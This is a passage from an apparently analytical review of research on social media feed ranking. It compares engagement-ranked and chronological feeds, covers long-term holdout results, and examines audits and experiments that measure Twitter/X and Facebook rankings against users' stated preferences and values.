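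Switching the algorithm off lowered engagement by an estimated 0.06 standard deviations, but the interval (−0.12 to 0.01) includes zero. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether switching it off has a smaller effect than switching it on.

There is reason to expect a difference, however, because people who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative political activists, while those who switched it off didn't significantly change the kinds of account they followed. Someone who has used the algorithm for years may therefore have a chronological feed full of accounts that the algorithm introduced. If so, a test that switches the algorithm off compares it with a feed it has already shaped.

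The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, yet they used X more when the researchers switched them to the algorithmic one. Their behaviour therefore went against a kind of stated preference. The study doesn't establish whether they were glad of the extra use. It found no significant effect on well-being in either direction, but it measured well-being as satisfaction with life, which an app's feed might hardly affect.

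The results also apply only to people who were already active on X. They don't show how the algorithm would affect new users, as the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). A company that wants to grow would care a great deal about new users, who follow few accounts and so have little to see in a chronological feed.

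Wang and colleagues asked about satisfaction with X itself. They recruited 243 users in late 2023 and used a browser extension to record what the participants saw. Participants used X as usual for a week. The extension then restricted their home page to the algorithmic feed for one week and the chronological feed for another, in random order.

In the algorithmic week, people loaded about 709 more tweets, and liked, retweeted or commented about 20 more times. Their average satisfaction was 3.21, against 3.23 in the chronological week, and the difference was not significant. Both were below the 3.38 average in the week when people could choose for themselves. Wang and colleagues think participants resented losing the choice. But the week of free choice always came first, so people tiring of the study may explain some of the drop.

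The study was small and covered only desktop use, but it found that the algorithmic feed clearly increased use with no detectable increase in satisfaction. This counts against treating additional use as evidence of additional satisfaction.

### Demoting clickbait and "trashy" videos

A platform can also keep a ranked feed but reduce the influence of predicted engagement by ranking items with poor quality scores lower. YouTube did this with videos it considered "trashy" or too much like tabloid journalism. Watch time was 0.5% lower three weeks later, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues take these figures from John Doerr's 2017 book, which quotes YouTube's Cristos Goodrow.

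Facebook ran the experiment in the opposite direction, giving a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms. The company called this a "minimal integrity holdout". Removing the penalties for clickbait and "adsfarm" content made the most difference. After one month, these users were more active by most measures, with impressions up by around 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

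In both experiments, low-quality items increased use at first and reduced it later. A plausible explanation, for which neither company has published evidence, is that people click on a misleading headline immediately but open the app less often only after weeks or months of disappointment. At Facebook, the ranking for everyone else was probably changing too, so the group may have missed two years of improvements as well as the original quality terms.

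The evidence is also weak. One result comes from an executive's account in a management book, and the other from a leaked document and a journalist's book. Cunningham and colleagues don't give a margin of error or the size of the long-term effect for either. Both results concern material that most people would call bad, so they don't establish that the long-term gains from demoting content always offset the short-term losses.

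### How a launch test can pick the wrong ranking

Companies typically decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks. YouTube's watch time was still down after three weeks, so a team that judged the demotion on watch time alone would have cancelled it.

To see how the error arises, suppose a new ranking promotes sensational videos, which makes each visit 1% longer from the first day. It also makes people slightly less keen to return, so visits fall by 0.1% every week.

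| Time since the change | Visits | Minutes per visit | Total viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | −0.2% | +1.0% | +0.8% |
| 10 weeks | −1.0% | +1.0% | No change |
| 26 weeks | −2.6% | +1.0% | −1.6% |

After two weeks, the new ranking looks like a success. The company could look at visits as well as viewing, but a 0.2% fall is easy to miss. If the margin of error is 0.3% for both measures, the test detects the gain in viewing but not the loss of visits. A larger sample would help measure the 0.2% fall, but only a longer test can show that visits keep falling.

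Companies use holdouts partly for this reason, and usually compare them with everyone else over six to twelve months. But users in a holdout get none of a team's new features, so if the team launched twenty changes and the holdout ends up more active, the team knows something went wrong but not which change to undo. Six months may also be too short. Facebook's public results show more activity after one month and less after two years, and the reversal could have come at any point in between.

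This makes some of Facebook's other decisions hard to judge, such as weakening its "bad for the world" demotion because sessions fell. Sessions might have kept falling, but if they would have recovered as YouTube's watch time did, Facebook gave up a better feed unnecessarily. The same uncertainty applies to the live tests of survey-based ranking, most of which ran for about two weeks or for an undisclosed time.

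Feeds that rank less by engagement do not always do better over time. In Facebook's 2018 test, the loss from chronological ordering was still growing when the experiment ended, and Twitter's holdout users were still seeing far fewer posts years after 2016. Demoting clickbait and abandoning ranking both reduce the role of predicted engagement, but their long-run effects appear to be opposite.

### The case for engagement ranking

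The chronological tests give defenders of engagement ranking a good argument. Several platforms report that people with ranked feeds come back more than people with chronological ones, and that the difference lasts for years. If ranked feeds merely exploited people's impulses, users should eventually learn that they get little from the app and come back less. These users could delete the app at any time, and they have far more experience of the feed than an outside researcher does. Returning every day also takes much more of their time than answering a survey.

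The argument is strongest against ending ranking altogether. Someone who follows 500 accounts can't read every post, and the newest posts aren't necessarily the ones she most wants to see.

One weakness of these tests is that the normal feed uses much more than engagement. Cunningham and colleagues write that a full ranking formula often contains hundreds of other terms and adjustments, including quality scores. When Facebook and Instagram users switched to chronological feeds in 2020, the share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. In Twitter's holdout, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher. Users of the chronological feeds therefore lost some protection from bad material as well as the predictions of what they would click.

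To separate the effect of engagement predictions from that of quality terms, a company would need a third group whose feed is ranked only by predicted engagement. Facebook's integrity holdout is the closest example, since its users' feeds kept the engagement predictions but lost many of the quality terms. Those users ended up less active than people with the full ranking. Some of the retention that platforms credit to engagement ranking is therefore probably due to the quality terms.

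On X, the algorithmic "For you" feed also includes posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, while the chronological "Following" feed doesn't. Gauthier and colleagues found that the average post had 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. Some of the additional use may come from this much larger supply of popular posts, which a platform could also rank by predicted survey answers.

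People may also return out of habit. Lasting effects don't rule this out, because habits last too, and some formal models describe users who keep coming back until they suddenly quit. Most people leave the algorithmic feed on, but that doesn't prove much either, because people seldom change defaults. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. An internal Meta document from 2021, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, compared two ways of letting users hide the like counts on their posts. When users had to turn the feature on, 0.72% did, and when it was on by default, 35% left it on.

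The company can't tell from the return visits whether people came back out of habit or satisfaction. It would have to ask both groups whether they were glad of the time they had spent. The little evidence there is, from Wang and colleagues, suggests that the two feeds are about equal in this respect.

These tests are also limited because they change only what a small group reads. The 1% of users in Twitter's test saw tweets in chronological order, but the people who wrote those tweets were competing for attention in everyone else's ranked feeds. The comparison therefore misses any harm that reaches both groups, as it did with Facebook's 2018 change. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this limitation of the 2020 election study, which could not capture how ranking changes what people post.

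The same limitation could hide benefits of ranking. People with chronological feeds may like and comment less, so their friends, most of whom have the normal feed, may get fewer responses and post less. A company that compares the two groups' own use would miss this loss.

Simulations can estimate what would happen if everyone switched feeds at once, but the results depend on their assumptions. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed for all users reduces engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, although it increases engagement in about a third of the months. These changes come entirely from how users divide their attention among accounts they had already retweeted. The simulation therefore does not show what those accounts would write if nobody's feed rewarded engagement.

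### Why satisfaction surveys seldom move

User-level surveys of satisfaction or well-being are unlikely to settle the argument because they rarely detect any difference, as Facebook found. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, a change of 0.05 standard deviations is equivalent to one person in twenty raising their answer by a point.

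By the usual statistical standards, an experiment needs about 6,300 answers from each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. Few people answer surveys, so only the largest platforms can run such tests. Gauthier and colleagues split the 1,206 participants who started on the chronological feed into two groups. They estimated that switching on the algorithm lowered well-being by 0.03 standard deviations, and the P value implies a margin of error of about 0.07. The result is compatible with no effect, but also with a harm that would matter if it affected millions of people.

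Averages can also hide a large effect on a few users. Suppose a change improves well-being by 0.2 standard deviations for one person in ten and does nothing for the rest. The average would rise by 0.02 standard deviations, and a company would need about 39,000 answers per group to detect the change. Workshop participants disagreed about how common such cases are. Several platforms said they often saw large differences between countries, age groups, and heavy and light users, while others thought such differences were rare.

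The timing of a survey also affects what it finds. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds and asked how they felt. When people saw fewer of these posts, their ratings for "angry" fell by about 5 points and those for "sad" by almost 4. When they saw more, both ratings rose by similar amounts. But these changes appeared only when the researchers asked within the feed. When they asked after the experiment, the groups' emotions did not differ significantly. The number of daily sessions did not differ significantly either. A company that looked only at retention and a later survey would have missed the effect on how people felt while reading.

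Answers to general survey questions also depend on much more than the ranking. Someone's satisfaction with Facebook may depend on whether her friends use it, and her satisfaction with life on her job or health. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% without affecting general well-being. One platform at the workshop summed up its experience as "a narrow scope works". A platform can reduce how often strangers send teenagers unwanted messages and measure the reduction, but making teenagers happier in general is much harder.

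Another platform suggested testing larger ranking changes and asking people about their last session. This question covers the whole visit, and people answer it while they still remember it. It could be especially useful in a chronological-feed experiment, where the company already knows that people spend less time and could learn whether they think that time was better spent.

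## Audits comparing Twitter/X feeds with what users say they want

People use a platform less when its feed is chronological, but companies have published almost nothing on whether people want the posts that ranking picks for them. Outside researchers have tried to find out by copying posts from users' feeds and comparing them with the users' survey answers. Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users about individual tweets in February 2023 and published the results two years later in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A group led by Ziv Epstein compared X users' feeds in late 2024 with what those users said they valued in life.

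Researchers call these studies audits because they examine a system from outside. Neither research group changed what users saw on the platform, so the audits describe which posts the ranking algorithm selected at one moment. They can't show how people would fare after months with a different feed.

### Asking about each tweet

Milli and colleagues recruited Americans through CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays people for online tasks. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked for each participant's home page, while hiding them from the participant. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. They left out advertisements.

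The participant then answered questions about every tweet from the two feeds, mixed in random order. She rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the tweet's author seemed, and how much of each emotion the tweet made her feel. If she considered the tweet political, she also said which way it leaned, how it made her feel about people on the left and the right, and whether it expressed hostility toward the opposing side. Finally, she answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" to whether she wants to be shown tweets like it when she uses Twitter.

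This is an item-level survey like the ones platforms run, except that each person answered it about every tweet. The researchers collected 1,730 pairs of feeds from 806 people, 447 of whom took part more than once.

Each participant rated both feeds, so differences between people can't explain the differences between feeds. Milli and colleagues also registered their main hypotheses and analyses in advance, which kept them from picking outcomes after seeing the data. But they randomized only the order of the tweets, whereas Gauthier and colleagues assigned people a feed to use.

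### Angrier tweets and less welcome politics

Milli and colleagues report most of their results in standard deviations. For each person, they subtracted the average answer about the chronological tweets from the average answer about the ranked ones. They averaged these differences across everyone, then divided by the standard deviation of people's chronological averages.

People rated how angry each tweet's author seemed, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), and the ranked tweets scored 0.188 higher than the chronological ones. The chronological averages had a standard deviation of about 0.40, so ranking made a feed angrier by 0.188/0.40, or 0.47 standard deviations, which is about half the typical difference between one person's feed and another's.

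| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship (distance from the political center) | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about her political opponents | −0.17 |
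| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Among political tweets, 62% in the ranked feed expressed at least slight anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility toward the other side appeared in 44% of those in the ranked feed and 37% of those in the chronological feed. People reported that the ranked tweets left them feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, since companies test their rankings for retention.

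Twitter's ranking barely changed how many tweets people said they wanted. They said "yes" to 64.8% of the ranked tweets and 62.6% of the chronological ones, and "no" to about 13% of each. The effect of 0.06 standard deviations is equivalent to about one tweet in 43 moving up a step, such as from "indifferent" to "yes". The ranking had a much larger effect on how much people used Twitter, since those in its chronological holdout saw far fewer posts a day than other users.

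The effect reversed for political tweets. People didn't want 22% of the political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 16% of those in the chronological feed. They wanted political tweets in the chronological feed almost as often as tweets in general (59.8% against 62.6%), so their objection was to the political tweets the ranking chose rather than to politics in general.

The two feeds contained about the same amount of politics, so the ranking's small overall advantage must have come from other subjects. Predicting what people will click, like or reply to may therefore be a reasonable way to find the football or cooking tweets they want, but a poor way to find the political tweets they want. Facebook had reached a similar conclusion about political posts in 2021.

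### News outlets, commentators and Elon Musk

A chronological feed favors accounts that post often. Milli and colleagues found 532 tweets from Reuters and 529 from the New York Times in the chronological feeds, but only 135 from the Times in the ranked ones. Political commentators such as Ron Filipkowski and Jack Posobiec appeared more often in the ranked feeds. The difference in how much people wanted the political tweets from each feed may therefore partly reflect the difference between news reports and commentary.

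Elon Musk had bought Twitter less than four months earlier, and his account was the most common in the ranked feeds. His tweets appeared there 1,387 times, about 8% of all the ranked tweets, compared with 151 times in the chronological feeds. During the study, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets. Musk denied it. If the report was right, some of what Milli and colleagues measured came from a rule boosting Musk's tweets rather than from predictions of engagement.

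In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) analyzed the same data by account. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Musk's tweets appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the ranking than left-leaning ones, whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent.

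Accounts gained more if Musk had replied to or retweeted them, and if they posted more agitating material. When Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for these factors and for whether the account was verified, the advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared. Their analysis is correlational, so it can't show how much of the gain came from Musk's attention and how much from posts that provoked engagement.

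The participants' politics may have affected the result on stated preferences, since 77% of them leaned left. For left-leaning participants, the ranking raised the share of political tweets that leaned right from 8% to 16%. For right-leaning participants, the share that leaned left was 21% in both feeds. A sample with more Republicans might therefore have objected less to the ranked political tweets.

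The sample's politics can't fully explain the results, however, because ranked tweets made both left-leaning and right-leaning readers feel worse about their political opponents. Participants were also younger than the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, with 53% under 35, compared with 33% in the survey.

### Fatigue and the order of the questions

A session took about half an hour, and a political tweet could require 14 answers, so people probably grew tired. The researchers dropped anyone who failed attention checks, which removed about 15% of the completed surveys. Because tweets from both feeds came in random order, fatigue should have affected the answers about both. Careless answers would make the feeds look more alike, which is a reason to suspect that the true differences are larger than the measured ones.

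The order of the questions could have the opposite effect. People said whether they wanted to see a tweet only after judging how angry its author was and, if it was political, whether it made them think worse of the left or the right. That may have made them more critical of hostile tweets than they would be while scrolling. Because the ranked political tweets were more hostile, the survey could exaggerate how unwelcome they were. On the other hand, the point of asking people what they want is to learn what they think when they stop to consider a post.

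### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to simulate a different feed. They scored each tweet a person had rated in one session as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no". The ten highest-scoring tweets became that person's stated-preference feed, with ties broken at random. A second version broke ties by putting hostile tweets last.

| Measure, compared with the chronological feed | Twitter's ranking | Stated preferences | Stated preferences, hostile tweets last in a tie |
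|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility toward the opposing side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Reader's feelings about her opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

The stated-preference feed was much less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranked feed, though slightly more so than the chronological feed. It also contained far more tweets that people wanted, with an average score of 0.89 out of 1, but that follows from how the researchers built it.

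Milli and colleagues did not preregister this exploratory part of the study, and nobody saw or used the new feeds. The simulation used each person's actual answer about every tweet, but a platform would have to predict almost all of those answers, and such predictions are often weak. A real feed ranked by predicted answers would probably differ less from Twitter's ranking than the simulated feeds did.

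The pool of tweets was also small. Milli and colleagues describe it as about 20 tweets, but an average of 2.35 appeared in both feeds, so the pool was closer to 18. The new feed had to keep ten of these, and half the pool came from the ranking the researchers wanted to improve on. Twitter could choose from many more tweets.

People also said "yes" to about 11 out of 18 tweets. The average person therefore wanted more tweets than the feed had room for, so which of them she got was random. A question with more answer options could have separated the tweets she loved from those she would only accept, and might have produced a noticeably different feed.

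### More of one's own side

Most of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Of the three feeds that Milli and colleagues first compared, the stated-preference feed had the largest share of political tweets from the reader's own side and the smallest from the other side.

The fall in hostility was also one-sided. There were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on her opponents made up 33% of political tweets, almost the same as the 34% in Twitter's ranked feed. People who had just spent a minute or two considering each tweet still wanted to see their opponents attacked, which is hard to explain if hostile tweets succeed only because people react on impulse.

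Agan and colleagues had found the opposite on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced the preference for one's own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favor their own political side deliberately as well as automatically. If so, giving more weight to survey answers would remove some posts that people click on in anger, but could also show them less of what the other side thinks.

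The small pool may exaggerate this effect. Many of the tweets from the other side were in the pool because Twitter's ranking had selected them, and it tended to select hostile ones. People might accept polite tweets from their opponents if a platform showed them some. It is also not clear that seeing fewer tweets from the other side would make people dislike it more. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the stated-preference feed and Twitter's ranking.

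The tie-breaking version avoids much of the problem. Milli and colleagues subtracted half a point from any tweet that the reader had labelled hostile toward the opposing side. This penalty could only change the order of tweets to which the reader had given the same answer. For example, a hostile tweet the reader wanted scored 0.5, still above any tweet they were indifferent to.

Suppose a user says she wants 14 of the 18 tweets in her pool, and four of those 14 are hostile. If the system fills her ten-tweet feed by picking from the 14 at random, the feed will include about three hostile tweets. If the system first subtracts half a point from each hostile tweet's score, the other ten fill the feed, and she still gets only tweets she said she wanted.

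In the simulation, putting hostile tweets last cut the share of political tweets attacking readers' opponents from 33% to 17%, without giving readers more from their own side than the other feeds did. This appears not to reduce user satisfaction, partly because "yes" was the most favorable answer in the survey. If some people wanted the hostile tweets more than their replacements, the survey couldn't record that. The researchers, not the users, chose to put hostile tweets last, much as platforms add quality scores to their rankings.

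### Personal values and the "For You" feed

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about their personal values rather than about individual posts. The survey ran in September and October 2024 and used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which includes tradition, caring and the protection of nature. Quotas for ethnicity, gender and party made the sample more representative than the 2023 one.

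A browser extension collected posts from each person's algorithmic "For You" feed and their "Following" feed. A language model trained on people's judgments labelled the values each post expressed. People often disagree about these labels, so the researchers used a method that accounts for differences between raters. They then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to be promoted in "For You".

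X's algorithm tended to promote posts that expressed security, tradition and obedience to rules, and to demote posts that expressed caring and concern for others. Epstein and colleagues compared this pattern with people's own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, −1 when they are in reverse order, and 0 when they are unrelated. For example, if a woman ranks caring first, then nature, tradition and security, and an algorithm promotes security most, then tradition, caring and nature, the correlation is −0.8.

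The actual correlations were much weaker. People's values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values expressed by the accounts they followed, and of −0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to −0.13) with the values the algorithm promoted. The table gives the correlations by party.

| What the researchers compared with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
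| Values the algorithm promoted, in a second study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Values people thought the algorithm promoted | +0.031 | +0.162 |
| Values in posts people reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Values in posts people liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Values in posts people replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

The second study, a preregistered replication, again found a significant gap between the parties. But its result for Republicans was slightly positive, so the claim that the algorithm works against users' values is well supported only for Democrats.

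Correlations also varied widely between users around the average of −0.15. The confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.25. If the correlations followed a bell curve, the algorithm's promotion agreed at least slightly with the values of more than a quarter of users.

Despite the negative correlation, a user's "For You" feed could still agree with her values overall, because the accounts she follows mostly share those values and the algorithm shifts the selection only somewhat away from them. The study also covers only how the algorithm promotes posts from accounts that people follow, although "For You" includes many posts from strangers.

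The difference between the parties could arise even if X treats Democrats and Republicans the same. Epstein and colleagues report one set of promoted values for the whole sample. If they compared every user's values with that set, an algorithm that promoted tradition and security equally to everyone would still better suit users who care more about those values.

### Whether replies explain the mismatch

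Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain why the algorithm promotes values that users don't share. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they also reply to argue. If the algorithm counts an angry reply as a sign of interest, it will show more posts of the same kind to the user, who may reply to those as well.

Replies made up 6.8% of the actions the researchers recorded, but Twitter's 2023 code gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like and a repost twice the weight of a like. If the algorithm's predictions had matched the recorded proportions, replies would have added at least as much to ranking scores as likes and reposts combined. This makes the explanation plausible, although X may have changed the weights by late 2024.

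There is little direct evidence about replies. The analysis of people's own behaviour used 961 likes, reposts and replies made by 149 people over 24 hours. If 6.8% of those were replies, there were about 65, split between two parties. The correlations for replies are close to zero, so they show at most that replies match people's values less closely than likes and reposts do.

Another explanation is that the algorithm promotes whatever is popular across the platform. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies from all users matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', so such an algorithm would suit Democrats less, whatever they replied to. The researchers acknowledge that only an experiment could establish the cause.

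Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has partly supported the explanation based on replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* quotes him as saying that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds. He said X had recently multiplied the effect of that prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data, but he had little reason to invent the problem.

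Some accounts of the study went further than its results. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford HAI, the university institute that partly funded the study, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the paper, likes and reposts made up about 93% of the recorded actions and aligned with users' values in both parties. Only Democrats' replies went slightly against their values.

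### Whether holding a value means wanting a post

Asking a user about a particular tweet shows what she wants in her feed more directly than asking about her values. Someone who cares deeply about nature may open X to read about basketball. Someone who puts little weight on national security may still want to know that a war has started, and a post about the war could count as expressing security. In both cases, the algorithm could give the user what she wanted by promoting a post that doesn't match her values.

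There is some reason to think people's values and preferences are related, since their values matched what they chose to repost fairly well. But Epstein and colleagues did not ask whether people wanted the posts that the algorithm promoted, so their result is compatible with that of Milli and colleagues, whose participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall to the chronological ones. To find out how closely values and preferences agree, researchers would have to ask the same people about both.

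Ranking by values could also narrow what people see, as ranking by stated preferences did in the 2023 simulation. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for reordering feeds by values. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed in which every post agreed with the user's values would be "a very scary and dark reality". He speculated that many people also care about seeing a variety of views, but said he had no data on this. Schwartz's 19 values may not capture this wish for variety, and a survey about single tweets can't measure it.

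## Experiments with feeds ranked by stated preferences

The 2023 audit of Twitter simulated a feed ordered by users' own answers, but nobody read that feed. A few experiments have given people recommendations or feeds based on what they say they want. Most lasted a single session, and the largest gave each person just one article. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which people spent weeks using a feed ranked mainly by their own stated preferences and were then asked how satisfied they were. Meta ran a two-week live test of predicted survey answers, but used them only to adjust an existing ranking.

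### One article that people would ideally read

Someone may want to read about a celebrity's divorce but wish she preferred to read about pensions. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a recommender follows the preferences people wish they had. They first showed 898 people 52 posts of news articles. For each post, people rated on a 100-point scale how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read it. They also rated how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later.

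The researchers then trained models to predict a person's actual and ideal ratings of ten of the articles from her read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42. In the main experiment, 6,488 new people gave read-now and save-for-later ratings to the 42 articles. The researchers then recommended each person one of the remaining ten, randomly assigning people to get the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one.

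Both personalized recommendations did better than the random one on every measure. To compare the two, the researchers looked only at the 2,504 people for whom the models picked different articles. That was about 58% of the people in the two groups, assuming the three groups were the same size.

| Outcome | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
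| Enjoyed reading it (seven-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, and Khambatta and colleagues had preregistered a prediction about each, but the sizes vary a lot. The reported test statistics imply that the ideal recommendation raised the feeling of being better off by about 0.37 standard deviations and lowered enjoyment by about 0.26. Willingness to pay and the intention to return rose by only about 0.1.

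The choice to read an article also differed from a click in an ordinary feed, because participants had to read something. They chose between the recommended article and one that the researchers would pick at random from a set of ten. In the ideal group, 60% preferred the random pick. Everyone then read the recommended article whatever they had chosen, so that the ratings wouldn't come only from people who wanted to read it.

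On a real platform, most of that 60% would have scrolled past. If 100 people see each article, 52 read the "actual" one and 40 read the "ideal" one, so the ideal one's readers would have to find it worthwhile 30% more often to match the actual one's number of worthwhile reads. The average ratings don't show whether they did, although the ideal article's higher ratings for feeling better off and time well spent did not depend significantly on whether people had chosen to read it.

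The experiment is also an indirect test of engagement ranking, because the "actual" model predicted people's answers to a question rather than their clicks. That model was only slightly better than the ideal model at picking what people actually wanted. When Khambatta and colleagues checked both models on the training data, the actual model's picks scored 56.5 on actual wanting and the ideal model's scored 52.1. The gap on ideal wanting was larger, with 65.1 for the ideal model's picks and 50.3 for the actual model's. A platform with years of records could probably predict clicks much better, so switching to ideals might reduce engagement more than it did in the experiment.

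The training data also suggest that people's ideal preferences are more alike than their actual preferences. Personalization raised the average actual rating by 6.6 points compared with giving everyone the most popular article, but raised the average ideal rating by only 3.2 points. Many people would ideally read the personal finance tips, so a system that recommends by ideals may rank articles much as a quality score would. The researchers picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed so much, so the gap may be smaller in an ordinary feed.

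### Choosing movies against the clock

A defender of engagement ranking could say that the 52% knew what they wanted, and that "ideal" wants are just good intentions. This is easier to answer with a case where behaviour is mistaken by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's ideals. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) looked for such a case. They asked people to choose four movies from a list of 42, each recommended by a stranger, and randomly assigned the strangers' names to signal race and gender. Because the names had nothing to do with the movies, differences between the movies could not explain a tendency to pick those recommended by people of one's own group.

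The researchers rushed some participants, chosen at random, by giving them five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had fifteen minutes and a clock that counted in minutes. Among 981 people, those in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a movie if the recommender belonged to their own group. For those with more time, the difference was 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

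Agan and colleagues then trained one recommender on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first ranked movies recommended by people in the user's own group 2.7 places higher than the others, and the second ranked them about one place higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave weaker support. The own-group advantage was 0.5 points for people in a hurry and 0.8 for the rest, and neither was significant. The recommender trained on hurried choices still favored own-group names more, by 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the other recommender. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages away much of the noise in individual choices, so it can reveal a bias that is hard to see in the choices. This could explain why both recommenders were biased, but not why the one trained on hurried choices was more biased, since those choices were no more biased than the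 rest. The difference between the recommenders may be due to chance.

### Stated preferences as a yardstick for Facebook

Agan and colleagues also compared Facebook's ranking with what its users said they wanted. In interviews over Zoom, 662 Americans rated the posts from people that appeared among the first 60 in their News Feed, on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see). Interviewers recorded the apparent race of the person who posted each one. When a user rated two posts equally, Facebook placed the one from a friend of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average (standard error 0.21). Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places (standard error 0.40).

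Users' own ratings showed almost no such favoritism. For a group of 104 Americans, the researchers could compare three sets of ten posts.

| Set of ten posts | Share from the user's own racial group |
|---|---|
| Posts the user most wanted to see | 44.7% |
| Posts Facebook placed first | 50.5% |
| Posts the user had most recently reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

A feed ranked by users' ratings would have shown them slightly fewer posts from their own group. But nobody used such a feed, so the audit doesn't show whether people would have liked it or used Facebook less. Also, people can react only to posts they see, so the 59.9% figure partly reflects a ranking that already favored their own group.

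The researchers ran the same comparison on "People You May Know", which suggests new friends, and detected no favoritism. They think this is because people consider a friend request more carefully than a like, so Facebook learns from more deliberate choices. However, here they asked users how familiar each suggested person was, rather than how much they wanted that person as a friend, so the two results don't measure Facebook against the same standard.

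Agan and colleagues propose using a small number of ratings to correct click predictions. A platform would learn which kinds of post people click on more or less than their ratings justify, and adjust its predictions for those kinds. Suppose a model gives a celebrity post a click score of 12 and a cousin's post a score of 8. If ratings show that clicks overstate interest in celebrity posts by 7 and understate interest in cousins' posts by 1, the corrected scores are 5 and 9, and the cousin's post moves ahead. The platform needs few ratings because it learns the gap for each kind of post rather than for every post. The researchers did not test the correction on users.

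### Sliders for values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let users choose which values determine the ranking of their feed. A language model rates each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the post's score is the sum of its ratings times the weights. If a user sets caring to 1, wealth to −0.5 and the other values to 0, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for wealth scores 4 − 1 = 3. A post rated 0 for caring and 6 for wealth scores −3 and ranks lower.

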